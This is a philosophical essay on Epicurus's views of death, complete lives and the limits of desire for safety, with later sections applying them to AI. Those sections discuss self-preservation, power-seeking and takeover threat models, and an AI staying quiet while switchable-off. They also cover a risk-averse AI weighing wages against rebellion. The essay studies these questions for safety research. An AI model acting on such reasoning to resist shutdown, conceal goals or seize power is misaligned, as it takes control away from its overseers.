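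Mitsis imagines a man who believes he is thirty until he learns that his adoption agency made a mistake and he is twenty-nine. He has lost a year of his past, and few people in his position would grieve over it. Yet they would be upset to learn that they would die even a few weeks early. If they valued the length of their lives as such, both losses should trouble them.

Derek Parfit's hospital case may explain why the two losses feel different. A patient wakes up unable to remember whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it today. He hopes for the ten hours, because they would be over. People seem to care more about future pains and pleasures than about past ones, and Parfit thinks this attitude is rational. Mitsis replies that nobody experiences being dead, so we should compare death with harms we never notice. If a supposed friend secretly hates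 you for a year, with no effect on your life, it hardly matters whether that year is past or future.

Even so, Lucretius's argument works only against someone who values a long life for its own sake. A hedonist can say that he wants the pleasures still ahead of him and doesn't care about the number of years. Mitsis also concedes that the argument might instead lead a consistent person to regret the centuries before his birth. His tentative answer is that Epicurus thought it rational to care only about what we control, and we ultimately control neither the beginning nor the end of our lives.

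### Three ways to value a life

The dispute about KD 19 is partly a dispute about how the parts of a life combine. Voorhoeve compares three rules.

Bentham measures the value of a life by adding up its pleasures, each counted as its intensity multiplied by its duration, and subtracting its pains, counted the same way. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has a modern version, in which people rate the strength of their feelings from 0 to 6 over equal stretches of time. Voorhoeve thinks Epicurus cannot have held Bentham's view, because a reasonable person who did would long for more life and worry about losing it. This is a good reason to doubt that Epicurus was Bentham's predecessor, but it does not show that Bentham was wrong, since a true belief can be upsetting.

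Binmore (2015), in *Life and Death*, uses the methods of economics to defend some of Epicurus's views against utilitarianism. According to Voorhoeve, he proposes that only the worst and best experiences in a life count, and leaves their relative weight open. In a 2020 book he gives the worst experience absolute priority, so that a life is judged only by its worst episode. Duration does not count because of how he defines an episode, which lasts only as long as the person cannot tell one moment of it from the next. If a conversation in the garden starts to drag and someone begins to wish for a game of croquet, a new episode has begun. Binmore then simply asserts that people are indifferent to how long an episode lasts, which is the point Cicero disputed.

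On the completion rule, which Voorhoeve defends, the best life is one in which a person reaches tranquillity and keeps it until death, however long they live. Rosenbaum holds a similar view. If they are right, Epicurus's wise man does not add up tranquil days, so he is not trying to get as many as possible. He is also not settling for less than the best, since he thinks nothing is missing from his life.

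Suppose a tranquil day counts as 1 and a distressed day as −1, and consider four short lives.

| Life | Sum | Worst day | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 tranquil days | 10 | 1 | complete |
| B: 100 tranquil days | 100 | 1 | complete, and no better than A |
| C: 5 distressed days, then 100 tranquil ones | 95 | −1 | complete; the distress was worth bearing |
| D: 100 uneasy days at −0.1 each | −10 | −0.1 | incomplete |

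By the sum, the order from best to worst is B, C, A, D. By the worst-episode rule, A and B tie for best, followed by D and then C. By the completion rule, A and B are equal, and C is better than D, which never reaches its proper goal.

Binmore's later rule and completion rank C and D differently. In Voorhoeve's example, a person with a passionate but unreliable lover can either go through a terrible few weeks of breaking up or stay and be mildly miserable for years. On Binmore's later rule, this person should stay. His earlier rule gives the worst day weight w and the best day the rest, so life C scores 1 − 2w and life D scores −0.1, and C is better when w is below 0.55. The later rule gives the worst day absolute priority, which is hard to reconcile with LM 129, where Epicurus accepts long pains for a greater pleasure.

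The completion rule does not clearly rank A and C. Voorhoeve says that an episode of pain makes a life worse, other things being equal, so C should be worse than B. Since A is as good as B, C should also be worse than A, even though C has ninety more tranquil days. He does not commit himself to this ranking. He admits that his view provides no complete ranking of lives, so it is little help to someone choosing between two lives that will never be tranquil, and most people's choices are like this.

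### How long a life takes to complete

Rosenbaum and Voorhoeve disagree about what completes a life. Rosenbaum holds that nobody has to achieve any particular goal, and that a person lives completely whenever he is free from pain and fully engaged in what he is doing, without worrying about whether he will finish it. Voorhoeve holds that a person has to reach tranquillity by reasoning, reshaping his desires and choosing sensibly how to live, which takes years.

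Gisela Striker thought that any complete life must take time. It would be absurd, she says, to tell an opera lover that the first act is as good as the whole. Rosenbaum answers that lives, unlike operas, do not have standard acts. A career can always be more successful, and a man who has loving grandchildren can wish for great-grandchildren, so nobody can say when a life is complete.

Philodemus supports Voorhoeve. He says it is reasonable to try to live as long as possible in order to reach the complete life, and that some young people die miserably because they have not reached it. Elsewhere he writes that the person who has reached it "enjoys the single day as if it were an eternity".

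It seems odd that a life could become complete by reaching tranquillity two seconds before it ends. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Epicureanism and the Problem of Premature Death* (2018), which follows the classicist James Warren, reports that many Epicureans seem to have required a reasonable period of tranquillity, perhaps to show that the state was stable. This requirement need not mean that extra time has value, since the period may serve only as evidence, as when a doctor waits a month before declaring a patient cured. Even with the requirement, a thousand distressed days followed by a short but stable tranquillity make a complete life, and one still has to decide whether that life is better than a thousand days of mild unease.

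### Wanting tranquillity only if alive

According to Voorhoeve, the wise man stores grain because he wants to be tranquil in winter if he is alive then, and if he survived without grain he would be hungry. This desire is conditional. He does not want to be alive in winter in order to be tranquil, so he would lose nothing he wanted by dying in the autumn.

Voorhoeve argues that an Epicurean needs desires that do not depend on a long life, because early death was so common in the ancient world. According to the estimates he cites, a twenty-year-old had an 8 per cent chance of dying within five years. Anyone who badly wanted a long life would have had good reason to be anxious. Even someone who wanted only bread, water and friends could be afraid if he wanted them for another forty years.

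He applies the same idea to himself in his later article. He strongly wants to see all his children reach their mid-twenties. He must live to seventy to do so, and he has about a 17 per cent chance of dying first. To be tranquil, he might have to replace this wish with the wish that somebody close to the children will care for them until they are adults. Epicurus similarly arranged in his will for the care of his friend Metrodorus's children.

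Voorhoeve also uses conditional desires to defend KD 19. He accepts that if more good time would make a person's life better, losing it is bad for that person, even if he never notices the loss. So he has to show that more time would not make the wise man's life better. He assumes that something can be bad for a reasonable and well-informed adult only if it thwarts one of their desires. Death thwarts none of the wise man's desires, so it is not bad for him, and his life was already complete.

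A critic can object that this account makes completeness depend on what a person wants, whereas Epicurus spoke of how much pleasure there is. Suppose two friends are equally calm, but one wants tranquillity only if he is alive, while the other would like thirty more years of it and is not anxious because he comes from a long-lived family. They have the same pleasure, but on Voorhoeve's account only the first has nothing to lose by dying tonight, because he has trained himself not to want more. If one rejects Voorhoeve's assumption about desire, as many people would, the first friend has merely stopped minding the loss rather than escaped it.

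Voorhoeve's departure from pure hedonism could also be a problem for the ceiling. On his account, reasoning has no value apart from experience, but it amplifies the value of pleasure as a loudspeaker amplifies a voice. He cites as evidence that Epicurus prefers the unlucky wise man to the lucky fool (LM 135). If understanding makes tranquillity more valuable, a wise man who goes on learning for twenty years might have a more valuable life than one who dies after a week. To avoid this, Voorhoeve needs to say that understanding beyond what tranquillity requires adds no further value.

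### What Epicurus says and what his defenders add

The main idea of completion comes from Epicurus. He uses the phrase "complete life" in KD 20 and 21, says that the mind no longer needs unlimited time, and denies that death makes a life fall short. He also says that the mind does not shun pleasure, which conditional desire explains well. The wise man is glad of another day when it comes but does not need it to come. Voorhoeve quotes another fragment with the same thought, that whoever least needs tomorrow will most gladly greet it.

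Voorhoeve adds three things that are not in the surviving texts: a distinction between conditional and unconditional desires, the principle that only a thwarted desire can harm an adult, and the claim that reasoning amplifies pleasure. Rosenbaum calls his idea of complete living a hidden presupposition of Epicurean ethics and says he has described it but not argued for it.

A reader who wants Epicurus to be a strict hedonist can still reject the view that a tranquil life can be complete, so that more time would not improve it. Someone can need only a finite time and still prefer sixty years to forty, and Long and Sedley's reading preserves the common-sense view that a longer good life is better. But on that reading, Epicurus fails to prove what he most wanted to prove about death. The completion view amends his theory, but it keeps more of what he wrote than a view that adds up pleasure over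 time, and it explains why he thought death could not spoil a good life.

Cicero would probably have recognised Voorhoeve's repair of Epicurus's view. Cicero allowed that a person who values only virtue can ignore how long life lasts, and Voorhoeve makes Epicurus's good partly an achievement, which a person can complete.

### An agent that can extend its own life

Epicurus and his critics assumed that people have limited power over how long they live. An agent with much more of that power would act very differently depending on which of the three rules it followed.

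An agent that maximizes the sum always wants more time. If a tranquil day counts as 1 point and a distressed day as −1, the agent gains a point by accepting ninety-nine distressed days to get a hundred tranquil ones, and it should accept the same trade again when those days run out. The limit on each day's pleasure doesn't prevent this, because the number of days has no limit. Discounting the future limits the total, but the agent still wants more days. If each day counts for nine tenths as much as the day before, an endless tranquil life is worth 10 points, the first ten days about 6.5 and the first hundred about 9.9997. The hundred-and-first day adds almost nothing, but the agent will still take it if it can do so without giving anything up.

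An agent that follows Binmore's later rule has the opposite problem. Another day can never improve its worst day so far, but might be worse. Once it has reached the best possible state, it cannot gain by going on, so any risk of a new low is a reason to end its life painlessly now. Epicurus would have disagreed, since he says the wise man does not reject life (LM 126).

On the completion rule, an agent that has not yet reached tranquillity has good reason to stay alive and may endure a great deal to do so. Warren sees a paradox here, which Philosophical Disquisitions discusses. A person must lose the fear of death to become tranquil, but the fear seems reasonable until he is tranquil. After reaching tranquillity, the agent has no reason to endure hardship for more time, so the tranquil man should refuse the physician's month of nausea.

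It is harder to settle whether the agent would accept more time in tranquillity if it had to give up nothing for it. Suppose the agent is exactly indifferent between living tranquilly and being dead, so that both count as 1. If there is a 1 per cent chance that living on will bring distress, at −1, the expected value of living on is 0.98. A maximiser would therefore choose to die, just like the agent that follows the worst-episode rule. To avoid this, the agent must decline to rank death against a mostly tranquil life. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in painting may still be unable to rank them when the lawyer's salary rises slightly, whereas someone exactly indifferent would now choose law. Voorhoeve's refusal to rank all lives allows the agent to leave death and a mostly tranquil life unranked in the same way. The agent cannot leave death unranked in every case, though,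 because Epicureans thought it reasonable to leave life to escape severe and lasting pain.

Mitsis's defence of Lucretius is also weaker for an agent of this kind. If the reason to be indifferent to the length of one's life is that one cannot control it, an agent that can control it lacks that reason. The appeal to conditional desire still works, but only if the agent's death would thwart none of its important desires. Epicurus arranged for sympathetic Athenian citizens to inherit the title to the Garden, so that the school could survive without him. If nobody else could have run the school, his concern for it would have given him a strong reason to accept the physician's offer, however tranquil he was.

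## Whether more safety is always worth having

Someone who doesn't want to live longer still wants to be free from pain and fear while he lives, and that freedom depends partly on what he expects. In the fragment of *On the Goal*, Epicurus made a reliable expectation of health part of the highest joy. A man who has bread today but good reason to expect robbers tomorrow has therefore not reached the goal. More bread stops mattering once he has eaten enough, but it is less clear that more safety ever does, because almost anybody could be a little safer.

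### Power as a way to be safe

In the Internet Classics Archive translation of KD 6, Epicurus says that any means of protecting oneself from other people is a natural good. The Greek also contains words about rule and kingship, which some translators leave out. Peter Saint-Andre keeps them, and in his translation Epicurus calls the courage a king takes from his men a natural benefit of kingship. In both versions, he raises no objection in principle to becoming king in order to feel safe, which is surprising because he told his followers to stay out of politics.

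In KD 7 Epicurus considers people who wanted fame because they thought it would make them safe from others. He says they gained a natural good if their lives became secure, and otherwise failed to get what nature had prompted them to seek. He thinks security was worth wanting, and he judges these people by whether they got it.

KD 7 complicates Epicurus's classification of desires. The ancient note on KD 29 counts the desire for a crown as empty. But someone who wants a crown in order to be safe has a natural aim and a belief about how to achieve it. If crowns did keep people safe, the belief would be true and the desire would not be empty. Whether ambition is empty therefore depends partly on whether power makes people safe.

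KD 10 is conditional in the same way. If the things that please dissolute people freed them from fear of the heavens, death and pain, and taught them the limits of desire, Epicurus would have no complaint against them. He applies the same test to natural science, his own favourite study, when he says in KD 11 that we would not need it if these fears did not trouble us. A hedonist can hardly argue otherwise, because if pleasure is the only thing good in itself, then drinking, political power and the study of nature are good or bad because of what they lead to. So Epicurus's case against power rests on a factual claim, that power does not make people secure or that it takes away more peace than it brings.

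In KD 13 Epicurus says that protection from other people is useless while a person still dreads what is above the sky and below the earth. A king who fears hell will not feel better for having a tenth bodyguard. But if he has read Epicurus and lost that fear, the doctrine gives him no reason to stop adding bodyguards.

KD 14 is the hardest of these maxims to translate. *Principal Doctrines, 14*, on the website Lexundria, gives the Greek with two English versions. In Hicks's version, once people are tolerably secure against other people, power gives them a basis for the security of a quiet life away from the crowd. In Saint-Andre's, power and wealth give some safety, but the purest security comes from quiet and withdrawal. Power therefore supports the quiet life in Hicks's version but is an inferior alternative to it in Saint-Andre's.

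Both versions depend on a Greek phrase meaning "up to a point", which is also ambiguous. Epicurus may mean that power protects people only so far, or that they need only so much of it. An agent with better means of protection could reasonably go further on the first reading, but not on the second. The maxim is too short to show which he meant.

The wise man described by Diogenes Laertius takes some precautions. He will go to court, humour an absolute ruler when he has to, and care enough about his reputation to avoid contempt, but he will not become a tyrant or get involved in politics. His precautions take little effort, and none of them requires him to compete with anybody.

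### Lucretius on ambition

Epicurus does not explain in his surviving maxims why power fails to bring security. Lucretius gives two explanations, one about the motives of ambitious people and one about what happens to them.

In Book 3 of *On the Nature of Things*, in Munro's translation, Lucretius says that fear of death does much to feed greed and the blind lust for honours. People flee poverty and disgrace because these seem to them like loitering at the gates of death. They pile up wealth through civil war, rejoice at a brother's death and are afraid to eat with their relatives. Some die for the sake of a statue. Lucretius adds that fear of death can make people hate life so much that they kill themselves, forgetting that this fear caused their troubles. Dickinson College Commentaries' *nam quod saepe hominēs morbōs magis esse timendōs* (titled after the passage's opening words) notes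 that for an Epicurean this fear is mistaken in two ways, since death is not to be feared and a simple life is better than a rich one.

This explains why people like the worrier never have enough money. It applies less well to a calm person who doesn't fear death but wants a stronger door.

In Book 5 Lucretius describes the dangers of power. Early kings, he says, built citadels as refuges for themselves. Later, when gold had replaced strength and beauty as the source of honour, men sought fame and power to secure their fortunes and live quietly. They did so "in vain", in Munro's prose translation, because the struggle to reach the top made the road dangerous, and even those who got there were exposed to envy, which strikes high places like a thunderbolt. He concludes that it is far better to obey in peace than to want to rule. In Leonard's verse translation (1916), people then kill their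 kings and trample on the crowns they once dreaded, and everybody tries to seize power for himself. Exhausted by feuds, they at last accept magistrates and laws.

These are the people of KD 7 who wanted safety and did not get it. The story has obvious gaps as evidence. Lucretius says only that envy *sometimes* strikes, and he does not count the kings who died peacefully in old age or compare kings with ordinary people, some of whom also died violently. Epicurus needs that comparison, because a king's life could be dangerous and still be safer than an ordinary person's.

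The Epicureans said that wrongdoers live in fear. Plutarch answers that doing no wrong does not protect anyone from other people's crimes. He cites the tyrants Lachares, who made life at least as miserable for the Athenians as for himself, and Dionysius, who did the same to the people of Syracuse. Lachares is a pointed example because he ruled Athens while Epicurus was living there. Withdrawing from public life may keep a person from making enemies, but it does not stop someone else from seizing the city.

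Epicurus could reply that quiet people were still safer on average, and perhaps they were. In Lucretius's history, the laws that end the feuds protect everybody, including those who take no part in making them. But somebody has to make and enforce those laws, so the quiet life depends on other people's willingness to hold power.

### Safety among friends

Epicurus recommends friendship as the alternative to power. He says in KD 28 that among the limited evils of human life, friendship gives the most complete security. KD 40, the last of the maxims, describes people who gained the greatest confidence from their neighbours. They lived together most pleasantly, with the firmest trust, and when one of them died early, the others did not mourn the death as something to pity.

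In KD 40 Epicurus praises the greatest confidence and the firmest trust, not a moderate amount, and he can do so because getting them does not disturb anyone. An evening with a friend is pleasant whether or not it makes a person safer, while an evening spent flattering a general is worth having only for the safety it brings. This suggests that his limit applies to troublesome ways of becoming safe, not to safety itself.

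Epicurus's own community relied on trust. According to Diogenes, he would not let his followers pool their property, as the Pythagoreans did, because he thought pooling suited people who distrusted one another and so were not friends. Friendship also brings risk, since the wise man suffers when his friend does. Voorhoeve therefore thinks an Epicurean should choose friends who are able and willing to look after their own welfare, and other Epicureans are the natural candidates. The Epicurean should also avoid staking much on risky projects. Voorhoeve's example is Binmore's career, which included helping to run an enormous government auction and, by Epicurean standards, carried too much risk of things going wrong.

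### Always a little safer

Epicurus's own argument against secret crime creates a difficulty for this view. He says in KD 35 that a man who has secretly broken the agreement not to harm others can never be confident of escaping detection, even if he has escaped ten thousand times, because he could still be caught at any time before he dies. Lucretius adds that people have given themselves away by talking in their sleep. Epicurus assumes here that a remaining doubt is enough to spoil a person's peace.

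Plutarch turns this argument against Epicurus. A healthy man cannot be certain of staying healthy either, so he ought to be as uneasy as the criminal. Epicurus himself suffered from strangury, a painful obstruction of the bladder, and reported that he nearly drowned on a voyage to Lampsacus. If he answers that small risks need not worry a sensible person, then a careful criminal with a small risk of detection need not worry either. If he answers that any uncertainty spoils tranquillity, then nobody is tranquil. He could say that a criminal's risk is never small, which may have been true in a small Greek city, but that is again a claim about the facts.

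In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that human beings have a restless desire for "power after power" that ends only at death. He thought that even a man content with moderate power cannot secure the means he already has to live well without acquiring more. Kings, who have the most power, therefore try to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. Hobbes also denied that there is any greatest good of the kind the old moral philosophers wrote about, and he thought that a man whose desires had ended could no more live than one whose senses had stopped.

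Hobbes also says that people who love ease are disposed to obey a common power and give up the protection they might have got by their own efforts. Lucretius recommends something close to this. For both, someone who wants a quiet life can stop arming himself when a power he trusts protects him.

The modern version of the objection comes from the study of artificial intelligence. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) ask whether a superintelligent AI might get what it wants and then leave people alone, and they think it probably would not. They accept that some wants can be filled. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but once he can breathe he stops thinking about oxygen and does not stockpile canisters. Their main argument is that an AI would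 have many wants, and one insatiable want would be enough to keep it going (see "What an AI with a ceiling on its goal would do"). But they also argue that an AI with a single modest goal might never stop.

Their example is a superintelligence that wants only to paint a particular car red. Once the car is red, the superintelligence could still spend energy making sure of that, and it could build defences to stop anyone from ever painting the car blue. If it wanted to protect the car until the end of time, it would have a reason to prepare for aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

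The car raises two worries, whether it is red now and whether it will stay red, and Epicurus has a better answer to the first. The machine could always doubt that the car is red now, since a camera might be faulty. But on Epicurus's theory of knowledge, feelings of pleasure and pain cannot be mistaken, so the wise man does not need a second instrument to check whether he is in pain. He cannot know from his feelings whether he will be in pain next year, though, so the worry about defending what he has applies to him as much as to the machine.

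### Counting the guards

Suppose a tranquil man has one guard and a 1 per cent chance of losing his tranquillity. Keeping it has a utility of 1 and losing it has a utility of 0, so his expected utility is 0.99. Each time he doubles the number of guards, he halves the risk. The first doubling raises his expected utility by 0.005, the second by 0.0025, the third by 0.00125 and the fourth by 0.000625.

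If each doubling adds 0.001 in trouble and anxiety, he should stop after three, with eight guards and a risk of 0.125 per cent, because the fourth would gain him less than 0.001. If each doubling adds a thousandth as much trouble and anxiety, he should stop after thirteen, with 8,192 guards. If more guards added none, he should never stop, like the customer who could always add another granary.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general principle that if an agent gets extra options, keeps all its old ones and gives up nothing to get them, the best expected result it can achieve cannot fall. That result may not rise, though, and a resource that is expensive or brings risks of its own may not be worth having. A free guard helps the tranquil man only because it reduces his risk.

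Lucretius would say that the guards are themselves a danger. Suppose each guard brings a 0.01 per cent chance of betraying him, and that these chances add up. With N guards, his total risk in per cent is then 1/N + 0.01N. It is 1.01 with one guard, 0.52 with two, 0.29 with four, 0.205 with eight and 0.2225 with sixteen. He should stop at eight even if guards cost nothing, because doubling them again would increase the risk of betrayal by more than it reduced his other risks. The claim that power fails to protect people need only mean that power makes things worse beyond some amount, even if it helps up to that point.

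The man could also stop because he is no longer worried. Voorhoeve's threshold, the level of risk at which a person starts to worry, depends on the evil as well as the person. Most people would not worry about a one in a hundred chance of grazing a knee on the way to work, but would worry about the same chance of a serious accident. Voorhoeve thinks these differences do not matter, within reason, as long as people can get their risk below the threshold. If the tranquil man stops worrying when his risk is under 0.3 per cent, two doublings bring it to 0.25 per cent and he can stop.

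| Assumption about guards | Doublings | Guards | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling costs 0.001 | 3 | 8 | 0.125% |
| Each doubling costs 0.000001 | 13 | 8,192 | about 0.0001% |
| Free | no end | no end | ever closer to 0 |
| Free, but each adds a 0.01% risk of betrayal | 3 | 8 | 0.205% |
| Worry ends below a risk of 0.3% | 2 | 4 | 0.25% |

### How far the threshold helps

Ignoring risks below some threshold is the most Epicurean way to stop seeking more safety, because it follows from what tranquillity is. A person can also need fewer guards by raising the threshold, much as he can need less money by wanting less. Voorhoeve rules out raising it through self-deception, since the belief that one is safe must be reasonable. He gives no rule for how large a risk a reasonable person may ignore, so two careful Epicureans could differ a good deal over how many guards they need.

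The man stops at the threshold only if his goal is to be calm now and to have good reason for it. A risk of 0.25 per cent fully meets that goal. But if he also wants as much tranquillity as possible over the years to come, he still has a reason to reduce the remaining risk even though it does not worry him, just as a person who has stopped worrying about fire may still accept a free smoke alarm. A defender of the satiable reading who says that a third doubling would gain the man nothing has to treat small enough risks as though they were zero.

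Ignoring risks below a threshold can go wrong when the risks accumulate. Twenty independent risks of 0.25 per cent amount to a 4.9 per cent chance that at least one of them happens. So the threshold has to apply to the total risk over a definite period. A risk of 0.25 per cent a year comes to about 9.5 per cent over forty years and 92 per cent over a thousand. A person who expects to live forty more years may reasonably accept that yearly risk. An agent that expects to last for millennia, and wants to keep what it has throughout, would have to keep reducing it.

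Epicurus's view of death gives a partial answer. Much of what guards do is keep people alive, and if Voorhoeve is right that the wise man wants to be tranquil only on condition that he is alive, he loses nothing by a quick death. He still has to guard against living in pain or fear, but even then, Torquatus says, we may calmly leave life's theatre "when the play has ceased to please us". A person who thinks like this needs far fewer guards than Hobbes's king. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the machine with the red car, because someone could paint the car blue after the machine had stopped working.

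### A very capable artificial agent

The Epicurean limit on safety thus depends on whether striving for more safety disturbs the agent, whether small risks leave it undisturbed, and whether power fails to protect it. Any one of these conditions can stop the agent from adding guards if the condition holds strongly enough. They describe human beings fairly well, at least those living in small cities among rivals of roughly equal strength, but may not describe a very capable artificial agent.

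Ambitious people lose sleep, leisure and friends, but an artificial agent may not find effort unpleasant. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people who seem lazy grab resources eagerly in a board game, and that most of them have never had the chance to earn a billion dollars through work that felt easy. They suspect that the laziness comes from a lack of good options. This is speculative about people, some of whom do turn down easy money, but the second row of the table shows why it matters for machines. If a developer gave an agent a penalty for effort, the agent would still build thousands of guards if each took little enough effort. It might also build a servant that lacks the penalty and have it do the work (see "Whether a reasoning agent would keep such a limit").

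A satisfied agent with one goal may also have less reason to stop guarding what it has than a person with several goals. A tranquil Epicurean who spends the afternoon inspecting his locks misses a conversation in the garden, but a machine whose only goal is to have a red car gives up nothing by guarding it all day.

People stay calm about small risks because of how human fear works, but a machine that multiplies utilities by probabilities has no point at which a risk becomes too small to matter. Designers could add one by making the machine treat a car that is 99.7 per cent sure to stay red as a complete success. They would then have to decide what period the figure covers and whether it covers all risks together, and the agent might still meet the standard by taking over the garage. The red car objection assumes that the agent gives weight to every tiny change in probability. A maximiser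 does so by definition, but future AI systems may not be maximisers. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it looks hard to make an AI that is extremely smart but can't be bothered to reshape the world, and that developers don't know how to instil any disposition reliably.

In the case of power, Epicurus's claim could be true of an agent at one stage and false at another. An AI system that people can still switch off is in much the same position as Lucretius's kings. If people noticed it gathering money and computers to protect itself, they would have a new reason to stop it. Its attempt to become safer would put it in danger, so a calculating agent might prefer to stay quiet and useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also cautions that it takes a good deal of idealisation to assume that general resources such as money, energy and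 computing power help with every goal.

Lucretius's warning that envy strikes down the powerful applies only to those whom others can reach. His kings had to sleep, and the crowd that killed them was stronger than they were. An agent far more capable than everybody around it, with guards that could not betray it, might reach a position from which nobody could remove it. By the standard of KD 7 it would then have gained a natural good, and Epicurus would not object to the result unless the means had harmed the agent more than the result benefited it. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an agent might regard people as a threat even if people wanted nothing it had, because people could build a rival.

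An agent that nobody could hurt would have less reason to want friendship or justice. Epicurus thought of justice as an agreement "to not harm one another or be harmed" (KD 33), and he said that there is no justice towards animals that cannot make such agreements (KD 32). The agreement is worth making for people who can hurt each other, but an invulnerable agent would get little from it and would not need its neighbours' trust to feel safe. Plato had already asked in the *Republic* whether a man who was sure of escaping punishment would have any reason to be just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Epicurus does not take up this case, and suggests that he may have denied that anyone could be so sure. It also suggests another reply, that a person who knows what is worth wanting has no motive to take what belongs to others. That reply would cover an invulnerable agent too, provided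 that its wants, including its want for safety, were limited.

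## What an AI with a ceiling on its goal would do

Yudkowsky and Soares think it unlikely that all of an AI's wants would have limits. Their diver, once he can breathe, still wants wealth and a better world, and would probably take more of either whenever it came easily. They expect an AI to have a great many strange and complicated wants, so even if nearly all of them had limits, one want without a limit would give it a use for the rest of the universe.

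Even a very weak desire can keep an agent acquiring more if that desire has no ceiling. Suppose that a man gets one point of utility from thirty coins' worth of bread and nothing from any bread beyond that. Statues give him a thousandth of a point for each coin he spends on them, without limit. He spends his first thirty coins on bread, because each adds a thirtieth of a point, and everything after that on statues. He would do the same if statues gave him only a millionth of a point per coin, because more bread would add nothing.

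Yudkowsky and Soares compare how an AI might treat people to how people treat chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are endangered although many people care about them, because people also want land and wood. People can keep the land they have and take the chimpanzees' land too. An AI that would be satisfied with a few solar systems might still ruin the Earth, because it would start work here.

The strength of the extra want matters when the agent has something to lose. Suppose the customer can rob the treasury. If he succeeds, he keeps his bread and gets a million coins for statues. Each coin is worth a thousandth of a point, so his utility rises to 1,001. If he fails, he loses everything. Staying at home gives him 1, so he should try if his chance of success is better than about one in a thousand. Now suppose statues can add at most a hundredth of a point in total. Success is then worth at most 1.01,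 and he should try only if his chance is better than 99 per cent. He would still accept coins that put his bread at no risk.

Epicurus would probably have agreed that one limitless desire is enough to spoil a person's contentment. His remedy was to remove the desire. Someone who no longer wants statues, for example, gains nothing even from a free one. A designer who caps an AI's desire leaves it in place and only makes the AI pursue it less recklessly.

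Epicurus removes a desire by correcting the false belief behind it, which may not be possible for an AI. The host who feels disgraced without fish to serve has a false belief about dinners. An AI that wants to make paperclips, the field's usual example, may have no false belief to correct. It could understand that paperclips do nothing for it and want them anyway.

### Paying a risk-averse AI

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, in case developers fail to give them the intended goals. Each extra dollar or hour of computing would then add less utility than the one before. They consider an AI that has ended up caring only about paperclips. If it starts making them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill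 would give it something to lose by paying it a wage to spend as it liked, subject to some checks.

A wage would not deter a risk-neutral AI, one whose utility rises linearly with its resources, from trying to take over. If it thought it had an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade it. Even if they made that offer, the AI might not believe them.

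The function they use as an example is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. This has the same shape as the satisfaction of the man who always wanted another barn. Having nothing is worth 0, $100 is worth 0.632, $800 is worth 0.9997, and the whole universe is worth just under 1.

Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It distrusts people, and thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that they would pay the promised sum, x. Rebelling is worth almost exactly 0.5. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), so the AI prefers to cooperate when

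1 − e^(−0.01x) > 0.5/0.51

This means e^(−0.01x) must be less than 0.01/0.51, or 1/51. Taking logarithms gives x > 100 × ln 51, which is about 393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough. The size of the universe doesn't affect the result, because no prize can be worth more than 1. If the AI discounts future pay by 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day.

If p is the chance of being paid and q is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the payment has to exceed 100 × ln(p/(p − q)).

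| Chance of being paid | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 90% | 50% | $82 |
| 99% | 90% | $240 |
| 99% | 98.9% | $690 |
| 99% | 99% or more | none |

The last row shows where the proposal fails. An AI that is at least as sure of winning as it is of being paid will rebel whatever people offer, since no payment is worth quite as much to it as taking everything. Thornley and MacAskill accept this. They hope that weaker AIs will come first, including earlier versions of the same AI partway through training. A weaker AI would have to allow for the chance that an apparent opportunity to rebel was a test. People could pay it to reveal any goals its developers did not intend, or to do safety research that would help with its successors. The proposal therefore gives people more time, and its value depends on how well they use it.

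The number 0.01 in the function sets how cautious the AI is, and the paper suggests that a wide range of values would work. At 0.000001, the AI is almost neutral about gambles of a thousand dollars, and the payment rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. That is still far less than a very capable AI's work would be worth, according to the paper. But an AI can also be too cautious. With the number set to 1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than work for a 51 per cent chance of $394, because it would value the two sums almost equally.

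### A ceiling that the AI never reaches

Thornley and MacAskill's utility function has an upper bound, as Epicurus's goal does, and a few hundred dollars bring the AI close to it. Someone who has reached Epicurus's limit can turn down a free dollar, but no amount of wealth reaches the AI's bound, so the AI always prefers to take the dollar and to have a slightly better chance of keeping what it has.

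Getting rich does not make this AI any more willing to risk a loss, either. With a million dollars, it should still refuse a coin toss that would lose it $100 on tails, whatever it would win on heads. Losing $100 multiplies its distance from the bound by e, about 2.72, while the best possible win can only reduce that distance to zero. On average, the toss leaves it at least 1.36 times as far from the bound as before. An Epicurean with a million dollars would hardly notice losing $100. In this respect the AI is more like the traditional manager whom Philodemus criticised for being distressed by every loss.

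The function was chosen partly because it keeps the AI from becoming readier to take risks as its savings grow. The fully satiable function, min(w, n)/n, is closer to Epicurus but less suitable. Once the AI had more than n, further wages would be worth nothing to it, and it would be indifferent to gambling away its surplus. Its developers could still threaten to take away what it needed, but they could not pay it to work for them.

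The function also has no floor. Being $500 in debt is worth 1 − e^5, or about −147, so a moderate loss outweighs any possible gain many times over. Epicurus set limits to pain as well as pleasure, so his wise man does not have to fear unlimited pain. An AI with a ceiling and no floor can lose much more than it can gain, which leads to the most awkward objections to the proposal.

### Objections to the proposal

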